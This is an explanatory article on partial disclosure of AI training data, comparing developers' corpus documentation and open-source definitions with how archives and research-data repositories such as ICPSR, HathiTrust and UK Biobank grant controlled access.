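# Partial disclosure of AI training data, between secrecy and openness

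## Training data and the range between secret and open

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, it is mostly text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and conversations. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. The training data strongly affects which facts the model can reproduce, which languages it handles well and whose views it reflects.

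A model's training corpus is all of its training data, both before and after the developer filters it. Most developers of leading models keep their corpus secret, and a few publish all of it. Partial disclosure is between the two, and means telling some people some things about a corpus, under stated conditions, without publishing the whole. Authors want it so they can find out whether a developer used their books, and private individuals want it for similar reasons. Researchers mostly have other uses for it. One is the bias audit, an outside check of whether groups, languages or views are missing, over-represented or badly portrayed in the data, and whether the model reflects this. Another is checking for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training corpus. Developers advertise models by their scores on standard sets of questions, and contamination makes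 those scores misleading, as a leaked exam paper would.

### What goes into a corpus

Developers train their models on much the same types of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that European Union law requires, lists most of them. Web text comes from public datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and from the company's own crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. Partner firms supply archives that are not public. OpenAI uses people's conversations with ChatGPT and with the coding tool Codex, unless they have opted out. It used AI models, including its own GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, to write synthetic data, especially in areas where natural examples are scarce. The company also pays experienced professionals to produce samples of real office work.

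Developers use this material in stages. In pre-training, the model is trained on trillions of tokens, fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word, and learns to continue any text but not to follow instructions reliably. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of example conversations and of better and worse answers to the same request. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages for a Swiss model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages and then on conversation data in 149 languages. Some developers add steps in between. *Introducing Olmicro*, which announces a family of small models from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, reports that the largest was trained on 5.07 trillion tokens in pre-training, 100 billion more carefully chosen ones in "mid-training", and another 100 billion to let it handle longer texts. The last two stages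 make up under 4% of the total, so a developer can truthfully describe almost all of its data while leaving out the part it chose most carefully.

Filtering then decides how much of the collected material reaches the model, and the finished corpus does not show what was removed. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed toxic passages, personal information, and pages whose owners had opted out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. They also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls. OpenAI reports removing duplicates and low-quality pages. It also reports removing illegal content by using keyword rules, matching files against fingerprints of known material, and running classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories. Each of these steps involves a judgement. A classifier that scores pages for quality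 needs some standard of good writing, and text in a dialect can fall short of that standard for reasons unrelated to its worth.

### The two ends

GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in the EU in September 2026, is at the closed end of the range, and the summary just described contains nearly all that the public knows about its corpus. In it, OpenAI gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest option on the form, which covers a corpus of 11 trillion tokens as well as one of 200 trillion. The company names one dataset, Common Crawl, and lists categories of websites it crawled, such as patent repositories and region-specific portals, without naming any of the sites. Anthropic is even briefer in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5, where it describes a "proprietary mix" of web, public, private and synthetic data. Even at the closed end, then, developers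 now publish a few pages of general description.

At the open end, the Apertus team published the model's weights and training code, along with scripts that rebuild the corpus from openly available sources. Anyone with enough storage can rebuild and inspect the corpus, provided the upstream sources stay online. The current version, 1.5, appeared on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), and the team again promises all data and training recipes. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 with its training data, its code and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at successive points in training.

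Even with an open corpus, it can be unclear what "the data" includes. Ai2 (2025) gives a size of 5.9 trillion tokens for Dolma 3, the corpus behind its larger Olmo 3 models, while InfoQ (2025) reported 9.3 trillion. Most likely, one figure counts the mixture used for pre-training and the other counts the whole pool. The difference is harmless when both are open to inspection, but outsiders could not resolve it if the corpus were secret.

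Many models that the press calls open fall between secrecy and openness. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model, but keep the corpus private. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that such developers often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens. Nobody can read a list of training documents off the weights. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that questioning the model doesn't reliably show what was in the corpus either. A model can memorise a passage and never produce it, and it can also produce a passage word for word that was never in its corpus, by joining fragments from other texts.

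Models with open weights and undisclosed training data are gaining ground. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and had annotators record what the developers of 2,875 of the most popular models had disclosed. Models whose training data was disclosed and available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Part of that fall must come from a change in what people download, since the early favourites were mostly small text classifiers, cheap to build from well-known public datasets. But the trend is clear, and in 2025 downloads of models with open weights and undisclosed data overtook those of models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the data.

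### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers defend secrecy most forcefully on competitive grounds. The recipe of a corpus (which sources, in what proportions, after which filters) takes a lot of work to develop but is easy to copy. When California began to require summaries of training data, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and gives competitors "a roadmap". Developers also worry about lawsuits, since a full list of sources would identify possible plaintiffs. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law, because they expect California to enforce it through a statute with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, much less than the liability for copyright infringement. Another concern is privacy. Google acknowledges in its California disclosure that some of its datasets include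 personal information, and publishing a corpus would spread that information further. A public corpus also poses a safety risk, because it can give useful material to people who want to misuse or sabotage a model.

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, advise against taking firms' arguments for secrecy at face value, since the party that asks for secrecy is also the party whose mistakes it would hide. They hold that regulators can ordinarily demand the characteristics of training data without harming innovation. In their example, a firm with an infallible hiring algorithm would lose little by revealing its data, sources and labels. The example applies poorly to large language models. Shen and colleagues remark that little is known about which data gave R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its skill at mathematics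 and code, and rivals would pay well to find out. Still, all the reasons for secrecy are much stronger against publishing the entire corpus than against answering a narrow question about it.

### Four questions about any disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure is not binary, and that whoever designs it must choose what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. For a training corpus, timing and legal grounds can be grouped as conditions, along with matters such as confidentiality agreements. It also matters especially who can check the disclosure, because the reader of a statement about a secret corpus cannot inspect the corpus. A partial disclosure can therefore be described by what the developer reveals, to whom and on what conditions, and by who can check it.

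Anyone can read the categories and size ranges in OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra, without conditions, but almost nobody outside the company can check them. The Apertus release makes everything public under permissive licences, and anyone with the equipment can check it. When a court orders a developer to open its corpus to a claimant's expert, the expert can check it in great detail, but very few people get access, and they must follow strict rules.

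### Five levels of disclosure

The first question, what the developer discloses, needs a finer scale. Shen and colleagues provide one by sorting disclosures according to what the recipient ends up with.

Level 1 is documentation. Level 1a, dataset information, covers the size of the corpus, the kinds of source it draws on, whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Level 1b, supply chain information, covers who collected the data and when, under what licence or contract, and with whose consent, as well as who labelled it and what they were paid.

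Level 2 is access to the data itself. At level 2a, an outsider can submit a document and learn whether it is in the corpus, which is called a membership query. At level 2b, the outsider receives part of the corpus, a set of samples, or the instructions used to generate synthetic data. At level 2c, the outsider receives the full dataset.

Shen and colleagues then ask which level each purpose needs at a minimum, and what it would take to verify the answer. These are their results for data quality, representativeness and overlap with tests:

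| Purpose | Minimum level | What verification would take |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that the developer collected data from diverse sources | 1a and 1b | Higher access for regulators, such as 2a |
| Assurance of data quality | 1a and 1b | Inspection of the code that processed the data |
| Assurance that the data is representative | 2b or 2c | None listed |
| Assurance that training and test data do not overlap | 1a | Impossible for the whole process; the model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
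| Checking whether particular test questions are in the corpus | 2a | Access to the corpus; the model's behaviour may give hints |

At level 1a, an outsider can read the developer's assurance that it removed test questions from the training data. She cannot check any questions herself until level 2a, and even then she relies on the developer to answer honestly. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires 2a. For representativeness, they specify a sufficiently large random sample. Randomness matters because a developer that picks its own samples can pick flattering ones. They add that a representative corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because the developer can give some documents more weight than others during training.

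The numbering suggests that each level includes those below it. Shen and colleagues say that full access includes levels 1a, 2a and 2b. They rightly leave out 1b, since reading the data cannot show whether a writer consented or what an annotator earned. Including 1a is doubtful, because it covers filtering, and someone who has only the filtered corpus cannot see what the filter removed.

### An example: 500 questions and a dialect

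Suppose a developer has collected six billion documents, and its filters have kept four billion of them for training. An outside researcher asks whether any of the 500 questions in a test she maintains appear in the documents, and whether a filter removed text in a certain minority dialect more often than other text.

The first question concerns a small number of items. If all 500 are in the corpus, once each, no statistic about the whole corpus would reveal them, and a random sample of 10,000 documents would have roughly one chance in 800 of containing any of them. The researcher needs about 500 membership queries. She also needs an agreed definition of "in the corpus", because a question may appear there reworded, translated, or quoted in a forum post next to its answer.

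The second question is about a proportion, so she needs counts from before and after filtering. Say the developer collected two million documents in the dialect and kept 500,000. The filter then removed 75% of the dialect's documents, against about 33% of all documents, which is strong evidence that it treats the dialect differently. If she instead receives the four billion surviving documents in full, the highest level on the scale, she can count the 500,000 in the dialect, about one in 8,000. But she cannot tell whether the dialect is rare on the web or the filter made it rare, because she does not have the 1.5 million documents that were removed.

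## How archives and research-data repositories give access to material they cannot publish

Archives have practised partial disclosure for far longer than AI developers have. They collect the records of governments, organisations, families and individuals, but cannot publish many of them because people who appear in them are still alive or somebody else owns the copyright. Repositories that store surveys and medical records for researchers face the same difficulty. Both have developed routines for describing such material to outsiders and letting some outsiders use it.

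### Appraisal, provenance and finding aids

Archivists start by appraising material, or deciding whether it is worth keeping. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe how the Hoover Archives at Stanford do this. A committee writes a mission statement that names the subjects of the collection, then a more specific policy on what to look for and where. Curators judge each possible acquisition by its fit with the mission, its rarity, its authenticity and its likely value to later generations. Processors then go through the folders, index them, and throw out items that are irrelevant or too private. Archivists record these decisions as they make them, so that later readers can find out why something is missing.

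Under the principle of provenance, archivists keep each creator's papers separate and in the order the creator kept them, because they treat a record as evidence of the activity that produced it. A memo about dust levels in a factory means something different in a folder of compensation claims than in a folder of routine readings, and re-sorting the papers by subject would destroy that difference. Web corpora lose most of this context, because developers take pages out of the sites they came from and mix them with billions of others. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, note that most such corpora come with little or no information about context or origin.

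Readers navigate a collection with a finding aid, a description they can consult in place of the records. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *finding aid* gives the usual contents: who created the records, how the archive acquired and processed them, their size, subjects and arrangement, and an inventory of the series (groups of related files) and folders. A basic finding aid also lists access restrictions. For example, a reader can learn from it that box 14 holds a police force's disciplinary files from the 1960s and is closed until 2044, without learning any officer's name.

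Archives often close records for a fixed period. The US National Archives opens individual census returns after 72 years, so those of 1950 became public in 2022. Archivists also restrict individual series within a collection, for example opening a politician's speeches but keeping letters from constituents closed. They usually let readers see originals only in a supervised reading room. A closure period would address the competitive reasons for keeping training data secret, since knowing how a three-year-old corpus was put together is probably worth little to a rival. It would do less to protect privacy, because a person's medical history stays sensitive for longer.

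OpenAI never released WebText, the corpus behind its 2019 model GPT-2, but it published something close to a finding aid for it. The company listed the most frequent web domains in the corpus and explained that it had collected pages linked from posts on the forum site Reddit with at least three net upvotes. Outsiders then built a replica, OpenWebText, which other developers used to train later models. An auditor would find such a replica very useful, but a developer would take it as confirmation that a good description lets others reproduce the corpus.

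### What Jo and Gebru wanted to borrow

Jo and Gebru wrote mainly about collecting data and only partly about disclosing it. They complained that developers of language and image models gather data from whatever sites are easy to crawl, and so inherit the biases of the people who write there. They called this approach "laissez-faire" and contrasted it with the "interventionist" practices of archives.

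Jo and Gebru propose that dataset builders first publish a mission statement committing them to certain subjects or groups. People who appear in the data should have a say in how others label and use it. The model for this is Mukurtu, a platform where indigenous communities upload their own material, mark what is sensitive and decide who may see it. Smaller institutions should share costs in consortia, as libraries do, although Jo and Gebru concede that library consortia have created bureaucracy and that large firms may refuse to share. Builders should record what they add and remove, and several people should be involved in those decisions. Finally, data collection should become a full-time profession with a code of ethics. Collectors who break the code would risk losing their professional membership, which would give them grounds for resisting an employer who wants to cut corners.

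Jo and Gebru applied these ideas to WebText by drafting a mission statement that covered its size (8 million documents), selection rule and purpose. They drafted another for a companion dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online. WebText was built from pages linked on Reddit, whose users were disproportionately young, male and urban, so the companion's collectors would look for older people, women, rural residents and immigrant neighbourhoods, send out recording kits and gather oral histories.

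For auditing a corpus, the record of removals is the most valuable of these proposals. It would let the researcher in the earlier example tell whether a dialect was rare on the web or a filter had made it rare. A mission statement adds much less, since anyone who knows WebText's selection rule already knows that the corpus relies on Reddit.

Developers do appraise their material, as Desai and colleagues point out, but they use algorithms and seldom explain their criteria. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the rule left in much harmful language and disproportionately removed pages mentioning sexual minorities and pages in African American English. Researchers could discover this because both the rule and the source pages were public.

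Jo and Gebru admit that their methods would be expensive for datasets much larger than an archive, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep data to themselves. They also admit that careful selection gives power to whoever selects, but argue that having several layers of reviewers spreads this power more widely than having one engineer compile a dataset alone.

### One applicant, four kinds of access

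Research-data repositories offer more levels of access between open and closed than archives do. One example is ICPSR, a large social science data archive at the University of Michigan. Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether teenagers use more opioids in counties where a large factory has closed.

She starts with the public-use file, the form in which ICPSR distributes most of its data. Staff have removed, masked or merged revealing details to protect the people surveyed. In her file, they have grouped ages into bands and replaced the county with a region. She can download it the same day, but she cannot answer her question without the county.

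The restricted-use version of a dataset at ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, includes the county, which the public version omits. Before applying for the data, a researcher can read the codebook, which explains every variable, to check that the dataset holds what she needs. Her application must name everyone who will handle the file and the computers they will use, explain why she needs this particular data, and include an ethics board's approval or exemption. She chooses a security plan, such as using a computer with no network connection, and a legal representative of her university signs a contract with the University of Michigan. ICPSR then sends her an encrypted file. When her access ends, she must swear in writing that she has destroyed it.

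If the data is more sensitive, ICPSR keeps it and lets a researcher work on it in a virtual data enclave. She logs in to a remote desktop, where she can run any analysis the software allows but cannot move files to her own computer or the internet. When she wants to use a table in her article, she asks ICPSR to release it, and staff first check that it identifies nobody.

Researchers who need ICPSR's most sensitive data have to travel to Ann Arbor. ICPSR's *Physical Data Enclave* describes a room that visitors enter by appointment, without laptops or other electronic equipment. Staff also review the researchers' results. US statistical agencies run similar rooms, and courts have set up comparable ones for experts who inspect training data.

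For some restricted studies, ICPSR also has an online system where she can request analyses of data she never handles, and the software limits what the results can reveal. As the data becomes more detailed, ICPSR relies less on her promises and more on its own control of the computer. The contract with her university matters most when she holds the file herself, because ICPSR then has no other control over how she uses it.

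### The Five Safes and the check before release

Many data enclaves, which British institutions call trusted research environments, base their decisions on the Five Safes. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) defines each of them. "Safe data" means that the custodian has removed or replaced identities and gives researchers only what they need. "Safe projects" have approval and use the data appropriately, and "safe people" have training and authorisation. A "safe setting" prevents unauthorised use and lets data enter or leave only through approved channels. "Safe outputs" are results that staff have screened to ensure that the results disclose nothing about individuals.

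Output checking is the most laborious of the five. If the sociologist's table has a row for 15-year-old girls in one small county, and only one such girl was surveyed, the row could reveal to a neighbour who knows she took part that she uses opioids. The reviewer sends the table back, and the sociologist merges the row with others. A reviewer has to check every output for such cases, and *A multi-language toolkit* reports that staff shortages are holding back wider use of these environments. The toolkit automates part of the checking.

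*Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that the Five Safes have no objective standard for "safe", so institutions assess themselves by tests they devise. It also objects that the scheme judges risk at a single moment, although risk changes as data moves and copies multiply, and that it encourages box-ticking and gives no preference to strong technical protection such as cryptography. Supporters can reply that the scheme is a checklist and was never meant to replace law or engineering. That defence is weaker if a custodian can adopt the checklist without completing every item, as UK Biobank later did.

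Researchers who want genetic data usually also need a committee's approval, partly because even published genetic statistics can reveal that a known person took part in a study. The US National Institutes of Health keeps such data in dbGaP, its database of genotypes and phenotypes, where committees check each request against the uses participants agreed to. In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets expectations for anyone who makes genomic data available. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), that guidance centres on the Five Safes.

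### Computing on books without reading them

HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries and research institutions, holds millions of scanned books, many of them in copyright. It cannot let everyone read the copyrighted ones, but since 2018 it has let researchers run programs on the whole collection, which then held 16.7 million items (HathiTrust, 2018). The research must be "non-consumptive", meaning computer analysis that does not involve reading substantial portions of a book for its content. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) defines a substantial portion as one that could replace access to the book's expressive content.

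Researchers can use ready-made analysis tools on the web, download datasets of word counts that the centre has derived from the books, or, for more ambitious work, use a Data Capsule, a secure virtual computer that holds the text. In the capsule, they may look at particular passages to check that a program works, but they may not read whole books. They must submit their results in human-readable form for manual or automated review before taking them out.

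The centre allows exports from which nobody could easily rebuild a large part of a book. It allows word counts because they discard word order. It also allows lists of names and dates, topic models (groups of words that tend to occur together) and short excerpts around a keyword. The amount exported matters too, because anyone could rebuild a novel from a full set of its overlapping ten-word sequences, even though each sequence is harmless alone.

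The researcher in the earlier example could answer both of her questions in a capsule that held a training corpus. She could search for her 500 test questions and leave with a yes or no for each. She could also count the documents in the dialect before and after filtering. Neither task would require her to take out any of the text.

### How well it works

ICPSR says that it generally takes two to four weeks to approve a restricted-data application. *The VDE Application Process*, ICPSR's guide to the virtual enclave for its demographic collection, lists a wait of about one week and no charge. Both times are ICPSR's own figures and start when the application arrives, after the researcher has obtained the ethics decision and her university's signature. Most of ICPSR's restricted data is free because the US government funded it, but some studies carry a fee, and using a physical enclave adds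 the cost of travel.

Eligibility rules exclude more people than fees do. ICPSR usually requires the lead applicant to hold a doctorate, or a law or medical degree, and to belong to an academic or research institution. Students need a faculty sponsor. Journalists and government employees can ask for an exception, but self-employed people and others without an affiliation generally cannot get access. HathiTrust reserves capsules with the full collection for affiliates of its member institutions, according to the HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Tutorials*. Similar rules for a training corpus would exclude most freelance writers looking for their own books, and most speakers of a minority dialect who wanted to know how a developer had treated it. Repositories have a reason for these rules, since a contract with a university is easier to enforce than one with an individual, but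 the rules exclude many of the people with the most at stake.

Vetting did not prevent a serious breach at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on about 500,000 British volunteers. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed the charity to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings, most of which offered consultancy or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, without names or addresses. UK Biobank (2026) traced these three to projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. The charity could not independently verify this, and the third case remained unexplained. It believes that nobody bought the data.

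Researchers had been working on a supervised online platform that was supposed to prevent the data from getting out. Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of the data. From August of that year, UK Biobank marked its own files as non-downloadable, but it still let researchers export their results and did not check what those results contained. The people involved seem to have modified the data on the platform, so that the system treated it as their own work and allowed them to export it. The only safeguards against this were a written policy and some training. UK Biobank said that its procedures followed the Five Safes, but it had no working test for safe outputs, much the kind of gap that *Not fit for Purpose* had warned about.

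UK Biobank staff identified the projects by comparing the leaked records with what the charity had supplied to each one. Controlled access makes this possible because the custodian knows what each recipient received. But the tracing began only after a stranger emailed the charity, which was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web. Older copies are harder to trace. UK Biobank had acknowledged in March that some researchers had accidentally posted participant data online along with their code, and The Next Web reported dozens of such leaks.

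In June UK Biobank knew of no participant who had been re-identified without their own help. Honest researchers have nonetheless lost most of a year's work because of the breach. The charity closed the platform in April and planned to reopen it in phases from September. By 13 November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an independent security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government's permission. UK Biobank expects to have an automated output check early in 2027.

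In the meantime the charity chose a cruder safeguard. Its chief executive, Collins, promised in an April 2026 letter, *A message to our participants*, to strictly limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. A size limit works well against someone who wants the records of half a million people, but it would do little to protect a training corpus in which the dangerous items are small, since a page of instructions for making a weapon takes up less space than an ordinary chart.

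Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws the wider lesson that review before access is not enough. Inoue argues that custodians should keep monitoring how people use the data after approval, and that institutions should be accountable for what happens to it afterward. The breach supports this view, since the hospitals had passed the review and two of them blamed the leak on someone no reviewer had considered.

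### Where the analogy fails

An archive usually looks after other people's records, so it has little to lose if a reader finds something embarrassing in them. A developer that ran its own enclave would be depositor, archivist and subject of the inquiry, and would decide which critics to admit and which of their findings to release. The contrast is not absolute, since state archives long favoured the records of governments and elites, and UK Biobank collects the data it guards. But UK Biobank answers to a data protection regulator, an ethics committee and the health services that supply its records, and the government had it shut its platform within days. No comparable body supervises access to a commercial training corpus.

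Companies can let an outside archive control access to their data, at least in part. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shares data from its platforms through SOMAR, ICPSR's archive of social media data. Researchers who want the data from a study of the 2020 US election apply to SOMAR and work in its enclave. SOMAR's enclave is also one of two places where researchers can work with Meta's larger library of public posts, but they have to apply through Meta's own system. Even when SOMAR handles the applications, Meta decides what to deposit. An auditor of training data would need some assurance that the corpus in the enclave is the one the developer used to train the model.

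The size of a training corpus is a limited obstacle to access, because people can compute on trillions of words without much trouble. If an average HathiTrust volume has 100,000 words, the 16.7 million items it held in 2018 came to about 1.7 trillion words, within a factor of ten of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus. But archivists cannot appraise collections of that size by hand or describe them folder by folder. A finding aid for a web corpus would have to describe it by website, language and date, and software would have to write most of it.

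Consent would be harder to replace for a training corpus. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to take part and can withdraw, and after the breach the charity wrote or emailed those it could reach. A dbGaP committee judges each request against a consent form. Most people who wrote web pages never agreed to their use as training data, and nobody has a list of their addresses, so a committee for a training corpus would need another standard for judging requests.

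HathiTrust comes closest to that situation because its rule does not depend on authors' consent. The rule rests on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and it protects authors by limiting what leaves the capsule. It protects their expression but not the privacy of the people they mention. Researchers may export a list of every name in a book, and under the policy a passage that merely reveals facts does not replace the book. In a corpus of web pages, the same list could include patients on a health forum, and an ICPSR reviewer would stop it. A training corpus contains both copyrighted prose and private facts, often on the same page, so anything researchers took out would have to pass both kinds of review.

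## Dataset documentation written by developers

Few outsiders will work in an enclave that holds a commercial training corpus. Most have to rely on documentation, the developer's account of where a dataset's material came from, how much of it there is and what the developer did to it. This is level 1 on Shen and colleagues' scale and the least burdensome for developers, because they don't share any data. Documentation resembles an archive's finding aid, except that developers describe their own work and choose what to mention.

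### Datasheets and related formats

Makers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet that lists its tolerances and recommended uses. Timnit Gebru and six other researchers proposed the same for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. Their questionnaire for dataset creators has seven groups of questions. The motivation questions cover who made the dataset, why, and who funded it. The composition questions cover what each item is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether any are offensive or confidential. The collection questions cover how and when the creators obtained the items, whom they paid, and whether the people concerned consented. The questions on cleaning and labelling include whether the creators kept the raw data and published their software. The last three groups cover suitable and unsuitable uses,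 distribution and licensing, and maintenance, such as who corrects errors.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in the same year, apply only to language data. Dataset developers use them to describe the variety of language, the people who wrote or spoke it, and the people who labelled it. This format is the most relevant to the researcher in the running example, who wants to know how a developer's filters treated a minority dialect. It works poorly for a web corpus, though, because nobody knows who wrote most of the pages.

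Data cards, designed at Google, summarise a dataset in layers, so that a manager can stop at the top and an engineer can read on. The Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on the panel on packaged food, has a standard layout and includes some statistics that software computes from the data. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists a dataset's name, licence, files and fields in a fixed vocabulary, so that programs can find and load the data. A Croissant file can also include a fingerprint of each data file, which lets users confirm that they have the same version as the developer. But it can be valid without mentioning who wrote the text or what a filter removed.

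In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) raises a problem with all these formats. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then document the process as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers learn what is in the dataset, but not why it is there or that the developer could have chosen differently. Gebru and her co-authors partly anticipated this when they advised creators to read the questions before collecting any data. If a team revises a corpus for months, someone would also have to record each decision at the time, as archivists do.

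### A sheet for the example corpus

In the running example, the researcher asked about her 500 test questions and the dialect. The developer of that corpus might fill in a datasheet as follows.

| Group of questions | Developer's entry | Use to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | To train a general-purpose language model | None |
| Composition | 4 billion documents in 40 languages, with the share of each | None, because the dialect disappears into a larger language |
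| Composition | 500,000 documents in the dialect | Shows how much of it survived |
| Collection | Twelve named releases of Common Crawl | Lets her estimate how common the dialect was before filtering |
| Cleaning | Removed duplicates and low-quality pages | Almost none |
| Cleaning | Code of the quality filter and its cut-off score | Lets her run the filter on dialect text of her own |
| Cleaning | Removed 2 billion documents, including 1.5 million of the 2 million in the dialect | Answers the question about the dialect |
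| Cleaning | Kept the raw data | Means that somebody could check the counts |
| Uses | Removed documents that share a 13-word sequence with any of 30 listed tests | Helps if her test is on the list |

An ordinary datasheet would not include how many pages a filter removed in each language variety. "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) asks creators to describe any subpopulations, but only those in the finished dataset. The filter's code is the next best source, since a researcher could collect a few thousand pages in a dialect, run the filter on them and see how many it rejects.

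She can learn less about her test. If it is among the 30, she knows that the developer removed exact copies of its questions, but the check would have missed reworded or translated versions. If it isn't on the list, the sheet's only clue is the collection dates. Questions she first published in 2025 could not be in a crawl from 2023 unless she took them from older pages.

### Why "Common Crawl" is not enough

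Dataset documentation that cites Common Crawl is more informative when it names the releases used. Common Crawl publishes a new release roughly every month, most of them with more than two billion pages, so a developer who writes only "Common Crawl" may have used one or dozens. The release also affects whose pages are in the corpus, because many site owners have barred crawlers in recent years but their pages remain in older releases.

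Filters matter even more. Meta disclosed that 67% of the training mixture for the first of its Llama models came from Common Crawl and 15% from C4. But C4 is itself a filtered copy of one Common Crawl release, so 82% of the mixture came from the same archive. Only the C4 pages had passed through the "bad words" filter that disproportionately removed text in African American English. Islam and Zaman (2026) write in *What Carries Forward?* that naming such a source leaves open which material the developer selected and how it transformed it.

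Companies' own crawlers are even harder to assess. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run them, and Orr notes that outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover pages or which pages they fetch first. Earlier research on web crawlers found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Even a detailed count of removals omits pages that the crawler never fetched.

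### When a description may replace the data

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has made documentation of training data a requirement for open-source AI. Open-source software must come with its source code, but the organisation decided that training data is not a kind of source code. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights, the code and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This information must include a complete description of all the data, with its provenance and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. It must also list all public training data, and all data that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee.

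The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share any data they can legally share, and must say where to find public data that others can inspect and data that others can buy. They may provide a description alone only for the fourth class, data that cannot be shared, such as medical records.

The Open Source Initiative gives several reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. People who publish open-source software normally own the rights to it, but developers do not own most of what they train on. Requiring all the data would also confine open-source AI to what can be freely redistributed, which the organisation's *How we passed the AI conundrums* calls a tiny fraction of what powerful systems need. The same article compares a model with Emacs, a text editor that everyone accepts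 as open source even when it runs on a Mac and depends on Apple's proprietary libraries. The organisation also holds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need its training data.

Opponents think this concedes too much. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, attacked the definition in the week of its release, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of offices that manage open-source software for companies and public bodies, quote him as saying that he does not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires using only public training sets, and that he expects the answer to take at least a decade. The Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data non-free, but thinks using it could be ethically excusable. Others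 complain that the rule is too strict. People have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code, and none of the top commercial releases met the definition.

*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's forum, rejects the comparison with Emacs because anyone can run Emacs on a Mac and verify what it does, whereas a model's output depends on data that outsiders cannot see. This objection is decisive for an auditor, who wants to know what is in the data, while the definition was written for people who want to rebuild or modify the system. The Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about a draft of the definition, gives an example. If a developer trains a model on data licensed from Reddit, and others can build an equivalent system with Reddit pages from Common Crawl, the model would qualify as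 open source. Yet a search of the Common Crawl pages could miss the researcher's 500 questions even if they were in the licensed data.

The exception for unshareable data is also largely untested. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that five model families met it, including Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5, but the developers of all five relied on public datasets. The organisation does not review individual systems, so each developer decides for itself which of its data cannot be shared.

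### What developers document in practice

The longest-running measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They award a company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although part of the fall must come from changes in the scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some others had become stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

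Companies scored an average of 31% on how they acquired their data. They averaged 15% on its properties, such as size and mix of languages, which was the lowest result for any topic, and eight of the 13 scored zero. AI21 Labs earned 92% for acquisition and zero for properties, so it disclosed a good deal about where its data came from but not how much there was. IBM earned every point on both topics and was the only company to name its licensed sources. Wan and colleagues conclude, fairly, that secrecy about data is largely a choice, but openness was probably an easier choice for IBM than for OpenAI. IBM sells to businesses that want assurance, and it says its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, so rivals have less to gain from knowing how it was made.

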